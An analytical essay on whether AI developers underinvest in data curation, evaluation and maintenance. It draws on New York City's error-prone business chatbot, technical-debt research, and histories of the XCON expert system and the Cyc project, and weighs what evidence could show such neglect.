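# Underinvestment in data, evaluation and maintenance in AI, from expert systems to frontier models

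## What the neglected inputs are and how neglect could be shown

Critics argue that the field of artificial intelligence invests too little in its slow, unglamorous work: gathering and checking the knowledge or data a system uses, testing the system, and keeping it correct after release. They have made this criticism since the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which reached conclusions by applying if-then rules from human specialists, and they now make it about large language models.

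A recent failure gives an idea of what they mean. In fall 2023, New York City released a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. Reporters who tried it the next year got answers that would have led employers to break the law, for instance by taking a cut of workers' tips. The city took it down in early February 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

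### The three inputs

Data curation means choosing, labelling, checking, documenting and correcting the data used to train or test a system. For a chatbot about city rules, somebody must decide which official pages it draws on, remove those that a newer law has made outdated, and settle what to do when two agencies' pages disagree. For a system that reads chest X-rays, doctors must label the images, other doctors must check some of the labels, and somebody must find out where the images came from.

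Skipping that last job can ruin a project. Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 studies from 2020 that used machine learning to detect Covid-19 or predict its course from scans, and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. In Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis*, Roberts gave the example of data that included images of children, who were far less likely to have the disease. With such data, a model could usefully do little more than tell children from adults. In a University of Cambridge release, his team warned against naive use of public datasets.

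Evaluation is testing what a system does, before or after release, against a stated standard. Evaluators write questions with known answers, have someone qualified grade the replies, ask the same question twice or with a spelling mistake, and set the pass mark before seeing the score. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. An accuracy rate also depends on the total used to calculate it. The agency behind the New York chatbot said that its answers were over 95% accurate, based on a count of recorded prompts. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) divided by the number of questions people had asked instead, and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025.

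The two sides also disagreed about complaints. Of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August, 50 (71%) gave it a thumbs-down. The agency instead put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, which is roughly 50 complaints out of 2,200 questions. Neither number measures how often the chatbot was wrong, because people who rate answers are an unrepresentative sample, and someone who gave no rating may have believed a false answer. Finding the error rate requires checking a sample of answers against the law.

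Maintenance is the work of keeping a system, a dataset or a benchmark correct as the world and its uses change. Minimum wages rise, councils pass laws, and people ask about things the designers never considered. Drift is a change in the world or in the incoming data that makes a once-accurate system less accurate, and somebody has to watch for it. Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that city officials chose to leave the chatbot online in the days after the first reports of its errors. They later added disclaimers and improved some answers. Auditors checking whether the city had fixed the old problems asked the chatbot about business trash disposal. It refused to answer, then gave a detailed answer when they asked the same question again.

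### What rules and trained models need

The three inputs look different in a program that follows written rules and in a model that learns from examples. A rule-based email filter, for example, might mark a message as spam if it mentions a wire transfer and the sender is not in the address book. A person wrote that rule, probably after talking to someone who deals with fraud, and the filter consists entirely of such rules. Curation here means getting the rules from specialists and checking them against one another. This work was so slow that builders of expert systems called it the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

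To train a spam filter, its builders collect thousands of messages that people have marked as spam or not spam, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly agree with those labels. The examples now have to supply what a specialist used to write as rules, such as a line about wire transfers. If the person marking the messages was careless, the model learns the mistakes. A wrong answer recorded as correct in a dataset is called a label error, and a label error in the test data also makes the model's score inaccurate. Large language models get most of their training from text that nobody has labelled, so a good part of their curation is deciding which text to include.

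Both filters need to be tested on messages their builders did not use, and both need maintenance. If fraudsters switch from asking for wire transfers to asking for gift cards, someone has to write a new rule for the first filter and make sure it doesn't conflict with the several hundred existing rules. For the trained filter, someone has to find and label examples of the new fraud and retrain the model, which may also change how it treats ordinary mail. A tester can read a bad rule in the first filter but mostly has to infer the trained model's faults from its outputs, so evaluation is a larger share of the work for the trained model.

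### Technical debt

Software engineers use the term "technical debt" for future work that someone creates by taking a shortcut now. The term grew out of a comparison Ward Cunningham made after helping to build a program for managing portfolios of short-term securities. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, Cunningham (1992) wrote, "Shipping first time code is like going into debt." He thought a little debt speeds a project up, as long as the programmers soon repay it by rewriting the code. Until they do, every minute they spend on code that isn't quite right counts as interest, and enough interest can bring a whole engineering organization to a standstill.

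Cunningham was defending some borrowing. He saw the alternative as working out a program in detail before writing any of it, which he likened to paying in full up front, and his customers cared a great deal about quick responses to a changing market. So finding debt in a system does not show that anyone made a mistake. The software writer Martin Fowler, in *Technical Debt*, asks whether the team took on each debt deliberately and whether doing so was prudent or reckless. He also doubts that the advantage lasts long, because he thinks poor internal quality starts to slow a team down within weeks.

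In 2015, Sculley, Holt and eight other Google engineers applied the metaphor of technical debt to machine learning in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They observed that machine learning systems are fairly fast and cheap to build and release but difficult and expensive to maintain. Tidying the code doesn't fix this, because much of the problem is in the data.

Sculley and colleagues give an example of a hidden data dependency in which engineers change a product numbering system and, to ease the change, keep both the old and new numbers as inputs to a model. New products have only a new number, but older ones may have both, and the model still relies on the old number for some of them. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model loses an input it was using, even though its own code hasn't changed. No warning appears because programmers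 have tools that trace dependencies between pieces of code but few that do the same for data. The engineers could have avoided this by testing the model with each input left out in turn, finding that the old numbers added little, and removing them. Sculley and colleagues recommend running this test regularly, which takes work even when nothing seems wrong.

Improvements can do damage too. If one team's data has a consistent error, another team's model may learn to compensate for it, and that model will then go wrong when the first team fixes the error without telling anyone. The engineers call this sort of entanglement "Changing Anything Changes Everything". For routine upkeep, they suggest comparing the mix of a model's predictions with the mix of actual outcomes, capping what a system may do before it alerts a person, and monitoring whatever supplies the data. Thresholds also need attention,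 since a cut-off score for spam set by hand may be wrong once the model has learned from new mail.

Sculley and colleagues are experienced people at one company, and their account should be weighed as testimony. They do not count systems or failures, and they concede that technical debt has no strict metric. A team that is still moving quickly may have technical debt that has not slowed it yet.

Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, searched 477 software projects for code comments in which programmers admitted taking a shortcut. These made up 3.95% of comments in language-model projects, 4.10% in other machine-learning projects and 3.23% in ordinary software. The gap is modest, and programmers in all three groups had removed fewer than 5% of the first admitted shortcuts in a file.

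The count is also rough. When the researchers read 377 of the comments that their software had flagged in language-model projects, they found that 166 were false alarms. Evaluation accounted for 8% of the admitted shortcuts, compared with 30% for deployment and monitoring. Because programmers can leave such comments only in code that exists, evaluation's low share might mean that the testing code is in good order, or that there isn't much of it.

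The vocabulary of AI debt keeps growing. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) takes 31 kinds of AI debt and works out what each would look like in agents, systems that plan, use software tools and keep a memory between tasks. The paper suggests where to look for debt but leaves quantifying it to future research.

### Three claims in one

It is easy to slide from "this team put work off" to "this team should have spent more", and from there to a theory about why it didn't. The criticism of AI runs together three claims that could be true or false separately:

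1. The spending claim: developers spend too little on data curation, evaluation and maintenance.
2. The reliability claim: the shortfall makes their systems less reliable.
3. The incentive claim: the shortfall exists because the people who decide are better rewarded for other things.

The spending claim is about underinvestment, which means spending less on an input than its expected benefit to everyone affected would justify. Suppose an extra round of testing costs *c* and lowers the probability of some failure by *d*, and the failure would cost everyone together *L*. Skipping the testing is underinvestment if *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. To use invented numbers, suppose the testing costs $50,000 and lowers the probability of a $4 million failure by two percentage points. The expected benefit is $80,000, so somebody should pay for the test. If the failure would cost $2 million instead,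 the expected benefit would be $40,000, and skipping the test would be the right decision even if the failure then happened.

A small budget therefore doesn't prove underinvestment by itself. Showing that too little was spent requires evidence about returns: how many errors another round of checking turns up, how much harm they would have done, what the checking costs, and how much of this people could have known at the time. A large budget doesn't prove that spending was adequate either. New York's chatbot was part of MyCity, a wider digital programme on which the city had spent more than $100 million by October 2025. Building the chatbot's foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000, but The Markup could not establish what maintaining it cost. Without knowing how much the city spent on checking the answers, one can't say whether it spent too little on that work or spent enough and managed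 it badly. The auditors criticised MyCity as a whole for poor project management and contract oversight.

Supporting the reliability claim requires a comparison, ideally of the same system before and after someone corrects its data or adds a test, with everything else unchanged. The next best comparison is between similar projects that spent different amounts. A failure alone is not enough, because more spending might not have prevented it. City officials told the New York City Comptroller's auditors that a generative AI may not always give consistent information. If that was the whole problem, more testing would have exposed the fault without fixing it, though it might have persuaded the city not to release the system. But the city did improve some answers after the press reports, so at least part of the problem was fixable. The Covid-19 models leave a similar doubt. Removing the children's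 scans would have eliminated a misleading shortcut, but the models might still not have been usable as tests.

A failure can also appear long after its cause. Researchers use the term "data cascade" for a series of failures that starts with an early problem in the data, and someone who looks only at the last failure will blame the wrong thing.

The claim about incentives needs different evidence, about what promotions, publications, customers and deadlines reward, and ideally about what people do when those rewards change. In the invented example, suppose the developer would bear only $1 million of the $4 million in harm. Its own expected benefit from the test is then $20,000, so it saves money by skipping the test, even though the test is worth running when everyone's losses are counted. Neglect can also have more ordinary causes. Whoever deleted the old product numbers may not have known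 that a model was using them. The agency in New York said it had turned to outside vendors because it lacked staff. Sometimes people consider the extra work and reasonably decide it isn't worth doing. Sculley and colleagues urge teams to value stability and monitoring as highly as gains in accuracy, presumably because they had found that teams often didn't, but a recommendation is weak evidence about what caused any particular failure.

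### Why failures alone would mislead

A further problem is that people usually argue for neglect by listing disasters, which can have other causes. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, has entries numbered up to at least 1,697. They include a police officer's use of a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing, which better data curation would not have prevented. Even a catalogue of purely technical failures would leave out the systems that worked.

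Suppose 800 out of 1,000 projects skimp on testing, and one project in ten fails whether it skimps or not. Then 80 of the 100 projects that fail will have skimped. Anyone who studies only the failures will probably conclude that neglect is to blame, though it was just as common among the 900 projects that succeeded. Hindsight makes this worse, since investigators look for skipped tests after an accident but seldom after a success.

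The bias can also run the other way. A developer that tests little finds few of the faults in its own systems, and the ones it misses may never reach a catalogue. New York's chatbot, for example, became a known failure because reporters asked it questions.

For these reasons, the seven cases that follow include successes. XCON, an expert system that configured computer orders at Digital Equipment, was useful to the company for years, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, greatly advanced computer vision. The cases also include Cyc, an expensive and disappointing attempt to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. The project paid for four decades of the work that critics say the field neglects, and it still fell short of its founders' hopes.

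## XCON at Digital Equipment: the cost of acquiring and updating rules

Edward Feigenbaum, whose Stanford group built several early expert systems, wrote about the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck in a 1977 paper, *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*. The bottleneck was a standard complaint by 1983, when Frederick Hayes-Roth, Donald Waterman and Douglas Lenat edited the handbook *Building Expert Systems*.

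John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, the main author of XCON, started writing it in December 1978 for the computer maker Digital Equipment. He called it R1, and XCON was Digital's name for it. *The Formative Years* (1981), his paper on the program's first two years, counts the rules, months of work and mistakes, which makes XCON a good example of how much work the bottleneck created.

### From an order to a computer

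Digital let its customers choose their own components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. For each order, employees called technical editors worked out whether the parts would run together, what the customer had forgotten, and where each part went. They gave diagrams to the technicians who assembled the machine. Digital had tried several times to automate the job with conventional software and failed.

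XCON at first configured only one computer model, the VAX-11/780. *R1* (McDermott, 1980), a technical report from April 1980, reports that customers could order about 420 components for it, each with about eight properties that mattered, such as its voltage or the number of devices it could control. That makes more than 3,300 facts, not counting any rules. A typical order had about 90 components. XCON first checked the order for missing or mismatched parts and added or swapped parts as needed. Then it assigned the components to cabinets, planned the floor layout and chose the cables.

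The rules for power supplies illustrate how XCON worked. Suppose the program has just placed a module in a cabinet and now has to provide power for it. One rule applies if there is room for a power supply at that position, the order has no unused power supply, and the program has already established the order's voltage and frequency. This rule finds a matching power supply in the component database and adds it to the order. The order now has an unused power supply, so a different rule applies and puts it in the empty space.

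But one kind of module, the unibus adaptor, also needs a particular voltage regulator. One more rule adds the regulator if the order lacks it, and another installs it along with the power supply. When a general rule and a more specific one both fit, the program uses the specific one. An average order took about a thousand of these steps.

### Why specialists left things out

Most of what the specialists knew had this form, an ordinary action with exceptions. They could easily describe the ordinary actions. Digital's staff tutored McDermott for five or six days and gave him two manuals. When he pressed the specialists for exceptions, they typically assured him that he had everything. He then wrote a prototype that got simple orders right.

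Then the specialists saw what the program did with harder orders and asked McDermott how it could have done that. The conditions it lacked were mostly ordinary ones that seemed obvious once somebody mentioned them. McDermott thought that people who configure computers store their knowledge in a way that makes it very hard to start from an action and list the conditions on it. He was guessing about the psychology, and he acknowledged that he might not have known how to draw out more detail. But he had seen the specialists leave conditions out, and it happened again. They swore that they had told him everything about two parts of the task, so he wrote those parts as fixed procedures. They were wrong, and he later had to redo both as rules.

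Showing the specialists the program's mistakes did work. McDermott ran orders through the program and had them check the results. When they found an error, he asked what they would have done and how they would have known to do it. Sometimes he only had to copy the faulty rule and add a condition. More often, the right decision depended on something the program had never looked up, and he had to write more rules to fetch it. One mistake also tended to remind a specialist of several related situations, so a single conversation could produce a handful of rules.

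This makes it hard to separate the cost of acquiring knowledge from the cost of testing. Digital could not have acquired all the rules first and tested them afterwards, because it found most of the exceptions through testing.

### Rules and the people who kept them

The prototype had about 250 rules and took three person-months to build. McDermott guessed that it contained about half of what it needed. By the end of September 1979 the number of rules had tripled, so special situations had taken twice as many rules as the basic task. Meanwhile, a Digital engineer was completing the component database. This took another three person-months because no single source in the company had all the information and much of it was not machine-readable. McDermott estimated that it took a little less than one person-year to get XCON ready for use.

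In 1980 McDermott and three colleagues rewrote the program in a newer version of its programming language. The rewrite took four person-months and reduced about 750 rules to about 500, and both results surprised him. Some of the reduction came from the new language and from removing rules that did nothing useful. About 150 rules went because the team could now see redundancies and generalize. The earlier redundancy was technical debt in Cunningham's sense, and it looks like the prudent kind, because McDermott could hardly have written the tidy version before the specialists told him what it had to cover. He expected the program to need more than one such rewrite.

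The number of rules was back up to about 850 by December 1980. Only about 100 of the 350 new rules filled gaps users had reported. The other 250 gave the program new abilities, such as following special instructions for customers who bought many nearly identical systems, or laying out the cabinets in a real room.

By then Digital had its own group of 12 people for XCON. Only five of them maintained and developed the rules. The others were a manager, three people who collected component data, and three who worked on "process", which meant getting information to and from the factories and sales offices. A program that had taken less than a person-year to build now took as many as 12 person-years annually, though this comparison overstates the upkeep because the group also extended XCON to other computers.

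Judith Bachant, who worked on XCON at Digital, published a retrospective with McDermott in 1984. The figures for 1982 and 1983 in KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, a secondary history, come from that article. The 1987 figure comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

| Date | Rules | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
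| September 1979 | about 750 | Specialists had reviewed its mistakes |
| Mid-1980 | about 500 | Rewrite |
| December 1980 | about 850 | New abilities and repairs |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | More computer models |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | Every system Digital sold in significant volume |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing every year |

Half of 6,200 rules is 3,100 a year, or about 12 every working day. Digital kept releasing new products, and each one could make an old rule wrong or incomplete.

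### How often XCON was wrong

Digital formally tested the program in October and November 1979, when six specialists examined its output for the 50 most recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest, or about 58 hours in all. If all six attended throughout, the test took about 350 person-hours, which is substantial for a program that had taken less than a person-year to build.

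The specialists found 12 mistakes in the 50 orders. If each was in a different order, 24% of the orders contained a mistake. The true share could be lower, because some orders may have had several mistakes. It could also be higher. In *R1*, a conference paper from later that year, McDermott (1980) described the 12 as pieces of faulty knowledge, and one faulty rule can spoil more than one order. All but two of the mistakes concerned details finer than human configurers normally worked out, so by the standard Digital applied to its own staff, the program had made only two. The specialists were impressed and recommended putting it to use.

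XCON went into regular use in January 1980. By April, specialists had examined its output for more than 300 further orders and found all but nine acceptable, an error rate of at most 3%.

In May the new group began to formalize the reporting of problems. Whoever supervised XCON at a plant filled out a form whenever a configuration looked wrong. From then until the end of the year, such forms came in for about 40% of orders. An engineer looked into each report, and the causes fell fairly evenly into five classes:

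- a wrong component description in the database
- a wrong rule
- a missing rule
- a mistake in the order data that someone had entered
- a misunderstanding by the person who reported the problem

The database and the rules were part of XCON, so three of the five classes of report were due to faults in XCON. Three-fifths of 40% is 24%, which suggests that XCON got roughly one order in four wrong. The reports were only "fairly evenly" divided, however, and if those three classes made up 50% to 70% of them, the rate would be 20% to 28%.

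This figure matches the 24% from the formal test only by coincidence, so it doesn't show that nothing had changed in a year. In the test, six specialists spent an hour on each order, and the developers corrected the program after every ten orders, so the program was better by the later orders. In the factories, a supervisor with other work to do reported the errors he noticed and presumably missed some. The orders had also become more complex by June, the rewritten program had replaced the old one, and in October XCON began to configure a second model.

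The jump from 3% in the spring is harder to explain, and McDermott did not try to. XCON was spreading to all of Digital's assembly plants in the United States, where the supervisors were new to it, and a standard form makes it easier to complain. Either could have raised the number of reports without any change in the program. The rewrite may also have introduced faults. The spring figure predicted poorly what the factories would report later in the year.

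After the formal test, people at Digital expected XCON to get at least 90% of orders right before long, and many were disturbed when it didn't. Yet its 76% roughly matched their original target for September 1979, which was a program that got 75% of orders right and was easy to fix when it went wrong.

McDermott's explanation was that XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, and his technical report contains some evidence for this. When he ran 20 sample orders, about a third of the rules applied to every order and another third to none. One can learn very little from a sample that small about the rarely used rules, and even less about exceptions for which nobody has written a rule.

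A careful test can still miss many of a program's gaps, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a program lacks rules for 50 unusual situations, each of which occurs independently in one order out of 200. Although each situation is rare, about 22% of orders (1 − 0.995^50) will include at least one. A test with 50 orders will expose about 11 of the 50 gaps. With those fixed, the program will still get about 18% of orders wrong, and each further round of 50 test orders will find fewer gaps.

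XCON completed orders by adding whatever was missing, which was one of the main reasons for building it. In July 1980 a plant manager complained about this. About 20% of orders arrived incomplete, and the plant would assemble what it could, add nothing, and ask the customer about the rest. XCON's diagrams were useless for assembling those orders. Using more orders in the test would not have revealed this fault. The specialists had checked whether the configurations were correct, but it seems nobody had checked whether a factory could use them. The fix took less than a person-month.

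### Later accuracy, staffing and savings

XCON improved over time. According to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University course page, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95–98%. The page doesn't define accuracy, so the figure can't be compared closely with those from 1980, but it is consistent with the other evidence of improvement. The data had also become harder to keep correct than the rules. In KubeDojo's account of the 1984 retrospective, wrong and missing rules now rarely caused trouble, while missing component descriptions and product changes remained a real problem.

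*R1 And Beyond* (1984), an edited version of a 1983 talk by Polit, who worked at Digital, gives the best account of staffing. Polit judged maintenance to be perhaps the most important step in building an expert system and probably the most expensive. Most of the people Digital assigned to maintain XCON were engineers without AI expertise, and none of them knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could take the program over from the university. Digital later set up a training programme of 14 weeks of classes followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, largely to avoid repeating this.

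Two estimates of XCON's savings are common: $25 million a year, from the Middlesex page, and $40 million a year by 1986, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Both refer to about the same time, so growth does not explain the gap, but the two estimates might differ in scope. By the end of the decade XCON was one of several related programs, and an estimate for all of them would be higher than one for XCON alone. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), by Virginia Barker and Dennis O'Connor, covers the whole group. (O'Connor had been XCON's main sponsor inside Digital since 1979.) One figure may also subtract running costs where the other doesn't. Neither source shows enough of its calculation to explain the difference, so the evidence supports little more than "tens of millions of dollars a year, by estimates nobody has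 audited".

If each employee cost Digital $100,000 a year (an assumption, and probably a high one for the time), even the lower estimate of $25 million would have paid for 250 people, about twenty times as many as were in the group in 1980.

### Did Digital spend too little?

On the whole, Digital does not seem to have underinvested in XCON. It paid for a formal test, a component database, a permanent staff, a system for reporting errors and eventually a training programme, and it used the program for years. It had good reason to spend this money, because wrong configurations led to delays and rework in its own factories. Unlike many AI developers, Digital both decided how much to spend on upkeep and bore much of the cost of neglecting it.

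A project can be worth its total cost and still neglect something that would have paid for itself. I don't think more testing before release is a strong candidate, although the error rate in 1980 makes it the obvious one.

A supervisor checked every configuration before the technicians saw it, so most of XCON's errors added some checking time but did not lead to a badly built computer. Ordinary factory work also produced new test cases every day, whereas the formal test had taken an hour of six specialists' time for each order. Releasing the program early, with a person checking it, was probably the most efficient way to find the remaining exceptions. Managers had expected too much of the test, which is a different mistake from underinvesting in it.

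The trouble with incomplete orders is a better example of neglect, on a small scale. It affected a fifth of all orders, and somebody could have discovered it in 1979 by asking a plant manager what happened to an order with parts missing.

Digital was also slow to prepare for maintenance. During the first year, hardly anyone there considered how XCON would fit into the company's work or who would maintain it. That is defensible, because few people at Digital expected much from the program, and hiring staff for it would have been risky. The company had less excuse with XSEL, a second expert system from Carnegie Mellon that helped salespeople put together orders, because by then it knew what maintenance involved. XCON's maintainers had no time for XSEL, so Digital again had to train people after the program arrived.

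Digital did not carry all of the early risk either. The manager responsible for the configuration problem would not fund the work until he had seen a prototype, so McDermott built one first. The US Defense Department's research agency had paid for the programming language. McDermott thought work on XCON would never have begun without his university's support for speculative projects. Digital paid readily for upkeep once others had shown it that there would be returns.

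### Making rules cheaper to change

By 1987, Soloway and colleagues considered XCON's performance satisfactory but found the program increasingly difficult to change. This was partly because of how it chose between rules. A more specific rule took precedence over a general one, so a programmer who added a condition to fix one case could also change which rule the program used in another. A reader could not tell when a rule would apply without knowing the other rules that might be chosen instead. McDermott had reported few such side effects in 1980, and they usually stayed within one part of the task, but the program had fewer than 800 rules then.

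Digital responded by starting to rewrite XCON in a new rule language, RIME. RIME made programmers state explicitly how the program should choose between possible steps. The old rules had left much of this implicit in their conditions. The Middlesex page says expensive rewriting was necessary to restore the system's operation, which is hard to reconcile with satisfactory performance. It seems more likely that Digital paid for the rewrite to keep future changes affordable. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential while the new version was still in progress, and one of them, Bachant, had helped to develop RIME, so their paper is not evidence that maintenance became cheaper.

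Paul Compton and his colleagues in Sydney took a different approach, based on their experience maintaining an expert system that commented on thyroid tests. They had noticed that specialists mostly justify their conclusions rather than explain how they reached them, and that the justification changes with the case. McDermott had found something similar with the configurers. Compton's group therefore designed ripple-down rules, a method in which specialists only have to justify their conclusions about particular cases.

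In a ripple-down system, nobody edits an old rule. When the system reaches a wrong conclusion, the specialist adds a new rule as an exception to the one that produced it, and the system checks the exception only when the old rule has applied. The system also stores the case that led to each rule. For example, a rule might attach the comment "consistent with an underactive thyroid" to a new patient's results, and a specialist might reject it. The system then displays the new case beside the stored one so that the specialist can pick a feature that distinguishes them, such as a drug that only the new patient is taking. The new rule corrects the comment for the new patient without changing it for the stored case.

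This largely removes the need for a programmer to work out where a new rule belongs. In 1993, Glenn Edwards, Compton and colleagues described PEIRS, a hospital system for interpreting pathology reports whose rules a pathologist maintained. The method has drawbacks. The same piece of knowledge may have to be added in several places, because an exception under one rule does not apply under the others, and the structure depends on the order in which cases arrived. The original version was also better suited to tasks with one conclusion per case than to a job like XCON's, where each part placed in a cabinet affects what can go in next. Specialists still have to keep checking the output for errors, so the method makes each correction easier but does not reduce the number needed as the world changes.

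### Little research on upkeep

People who worked on maintenance complained that the field paid too little attention to it. *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* (Bench-Capon and Coenen, 1992) blamed problems of adaptation for limiting the practical use of expert systems in law, where parliaments amend and repeal statutes at unpredictable times. It argued that developers would have to take maintenance seriously if these systems were to become more useful. Bench-Capon and Coenen were making a case for their own subject, and the complaint is not based on a count of papers or budgets. Diana Forsythe's fieldwork among expert-system builders offers more direct evidence of what they regarded as real work.

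At least some of the neglect has a less damning explanation if, as Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) wrote, very few rule-based expert systems had ever gone into operation. Most researchers in the 1980s would then never have had an old rule base to maintain. The paper describes maintaining one of the few in operation, a program that translated astronomers' proposals for the Hubble Space Telescope into the details needed for scheduling. Its original developer was no longer responsible for it, so other people had to understand and change the rules.

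## Cyc: four decades of paying for hand-written knowledge

Few rule bases lasted long enough to need much upkeep, but Cyc's developers kept adding to theirs for four decades. Douglas Lenat, an editor of the 1983 handbook on expert systems, started the project in 1984 at an industry research consortium in Texas. He and his staff set out to write down common sense, the everyday knowledge that people take for granted, in a form a computer could reason with. The work moved to a company, Cycorp, in 1995, and Lenat led it until he died in 2023.

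Cyc is the hardest case for critics who say AI systems are unreliable because developers spend too little on slow work on knowledge. The project paid for that work for forty years, so if they are right, it should have achieved a lot.

### Why Lenat wanted common sense written down

Lenat got the idea from two of his own programs, both of which ran out of things to discover. AM, his 1976 doctoral project, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It reached the natural numbers and the primes, then got stuck on rudimentary arithmetic. Adding more rules of thumb helped only for a while. His next program, EURISKO, could also devise new rules of thumb. It designed winning fleets for a war-game tournament, with Lenat deleting its bad rules every morning and adding others, but eventually it stopped making discoveries too.

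He concluded that people avoid this because they have an enormous stock of ordinary knowledge to fall back on and draw analogies from. Expert systems also lacked this knowledge. Lenat liked to tell the story of a medical program that diagnosed measles when given a description of the reddish spots on his rusty car.

A program could not get this knowledge from books, because books leave it out. Lenat (1995) gave the example "You have to be awake to eat", and pointed out that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table is not a table. An author who wrote such things down would confuse or insult the reader. Lenat therefore wanted people to enter them by hand until the program could understand ordinary text and collect the rest by reading. He called this priming the knowledge pump. The handwork would be a temporary expense that would end the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck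 for good. In 1985 he and two colleagues estimated that this stage would take about 150 person-years and end in 1993.

### From an assertion to an inference

One of Cyc's assertions is that people love their children. In logic it looks like this:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

The formula means that for every x and y, if x is a person and y is x's child, then x loves y. Lenat's last paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), written with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, shows what a program can do with this formula. In the paper's example, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether that person is smiling.

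The program needs five more assertions:

- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
- Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
- People smile when something makes them happy.

Cyc starts by assuming that the person is not smiling, then combines statements two at a time. The assertions about daughters and about loving one's children together imply that people love their daughters, so this person loves this daughter. After about half a dozen more steps, Cyc reaches a contradiction and rejects its assumption. These steps also explain the answer, and Cyc can list the source of every assertion they use.

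These assertions are only true by default, since some parents don't love their children. Suppose each step in an argument holds 99% of the time (an invented number), independently of the others. Every step will then hold in 94% of six-step arguments, but in only about 37% of hundred-step arguments. Cyc often produced arguments that long, so the quality of each assertion mattered a great deal. Cycorp's staff checked every assertion by hand to make sure it was true by default, general enough, and filed under the right contexts.

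Writing general rules saved Cyc's staff a lot of work. Someone might write that different horses don't share a leg, then use a software tool to widen this to say that different physical objects don't share parts. Widening it again would be a mistake, because different objects can share an owner. Covering every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living things with statements such as "no mouse is a moose" would take something like a hundred million assertions. Cyc's staff instead connected the program to the standard biological classification and added one rule, that two groups don't overlap unless one contains the other.

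Even with the knowledge written down, reasoning over it was too slow. Cycorp ended up with more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoning modules, such as one for balancing chemical equations. In a footnote, Lenat disclosed that the general-purpose reasoner had timed out on over a million queries in a row, and that the team had quietly turned it off about a decade earlier. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the staff asked experts how they did it quickly, and often wrote another module based on the answer. The old bottleneck had returned, because people were now writing methods of reasoning by hand as well as facts.

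### What it cost

The usual figures for Cyc are 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Yuxi Liu's *Cyc*, a critical history from April 2025, gives the same figures, but they are rougher than they look. Lenat and Marcus describe a project of 50 people over four decades, which comes to 2,000 person-years, and $200 million is exactly $100,000 per person-year. Liu pieced the numbers together from what Lenat and Cycorp had disclosed, so there is no independent check on them. Still, 2,000 person-years is about 13 times the 1985 estimate, and Cyc had not reached the point where it could learn mostly on its own.

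In 1990 Lenat expected to have Cyc primed by 1995. In 2001 he expected internet volunteers to help bring it to 100 million assertions by 2007. By 2016, when MIT Technology Review published *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, he was describing Cyc as more or less done, apart from specialist knowledge. But in 2023 people were still checking each assertion before it went in.

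If the pump had worked, new assertions should have become far cheaper. By Liu's reconstruction, an assertion cost about $5 from 1990 to 2010 and about $0.70 after 2015. The drop could mean that the pump was finally starting to work. It could also mean that Cycorp had moved to easier material, since business rules that a client has already written down take less work to encode than the difference between a fruit and a vegetable.

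### What people used it for, and how little anyone tested it

Cyc found customers. The Cleveland Clinic used it to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors entered queries such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window." The US government paid for a database on terrorism, which ran from 2004 to 2008 and contained more than 200,000 assertions. Users of both systems had to choose the right interpretation of their question from Cyc's suggestions, so neither is evidence that Cyc could read English unaided.

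The Cleveland project provides the best evidence for Lenat's strategy. He said in 2019 that it had required 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's queries predated the project. If so, knowledge written for general purposes did carry over to a specialized job. But this is the developer's own count, and it doesn't show that a purpose-built system would have done worse. A former employee suspected that some clients would have been better off with a purpose-built system, according to online comments that Liu quotes but describes as unverified rumours.

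The one good outside test of Cyc began in 2002, when Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, gave three teams four months to encode 70 pages of a first-year college chemistry textbook. Their systems then answered between 30% and 50% of unseen exam questions correctly, which was comparable to the human median. Cycorp's team could draw on thousands of concepts already in Cyc, but a team from the company Ontoprise started from scratch and finished in the same range. Graders rarely found a mistake in Cyc's explanations but marked them down because the chemistry was buried in trivial steps. The trial was a weak test of common sense, however, because this part of chemistry was fairly self-contained, which was partly why Vulcan had picked it.

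In 2015 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both sympathetic to building knowledge into AI, complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could and couldn't do. Several organizations had tested it but kept the results private. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc the most notorious failure in the history of AI. Without published tests, people can judge that claim only by how little Cyc visibly achieved, which is reasonable grounds to suspect it failed but much weaker evidence than a measurement.

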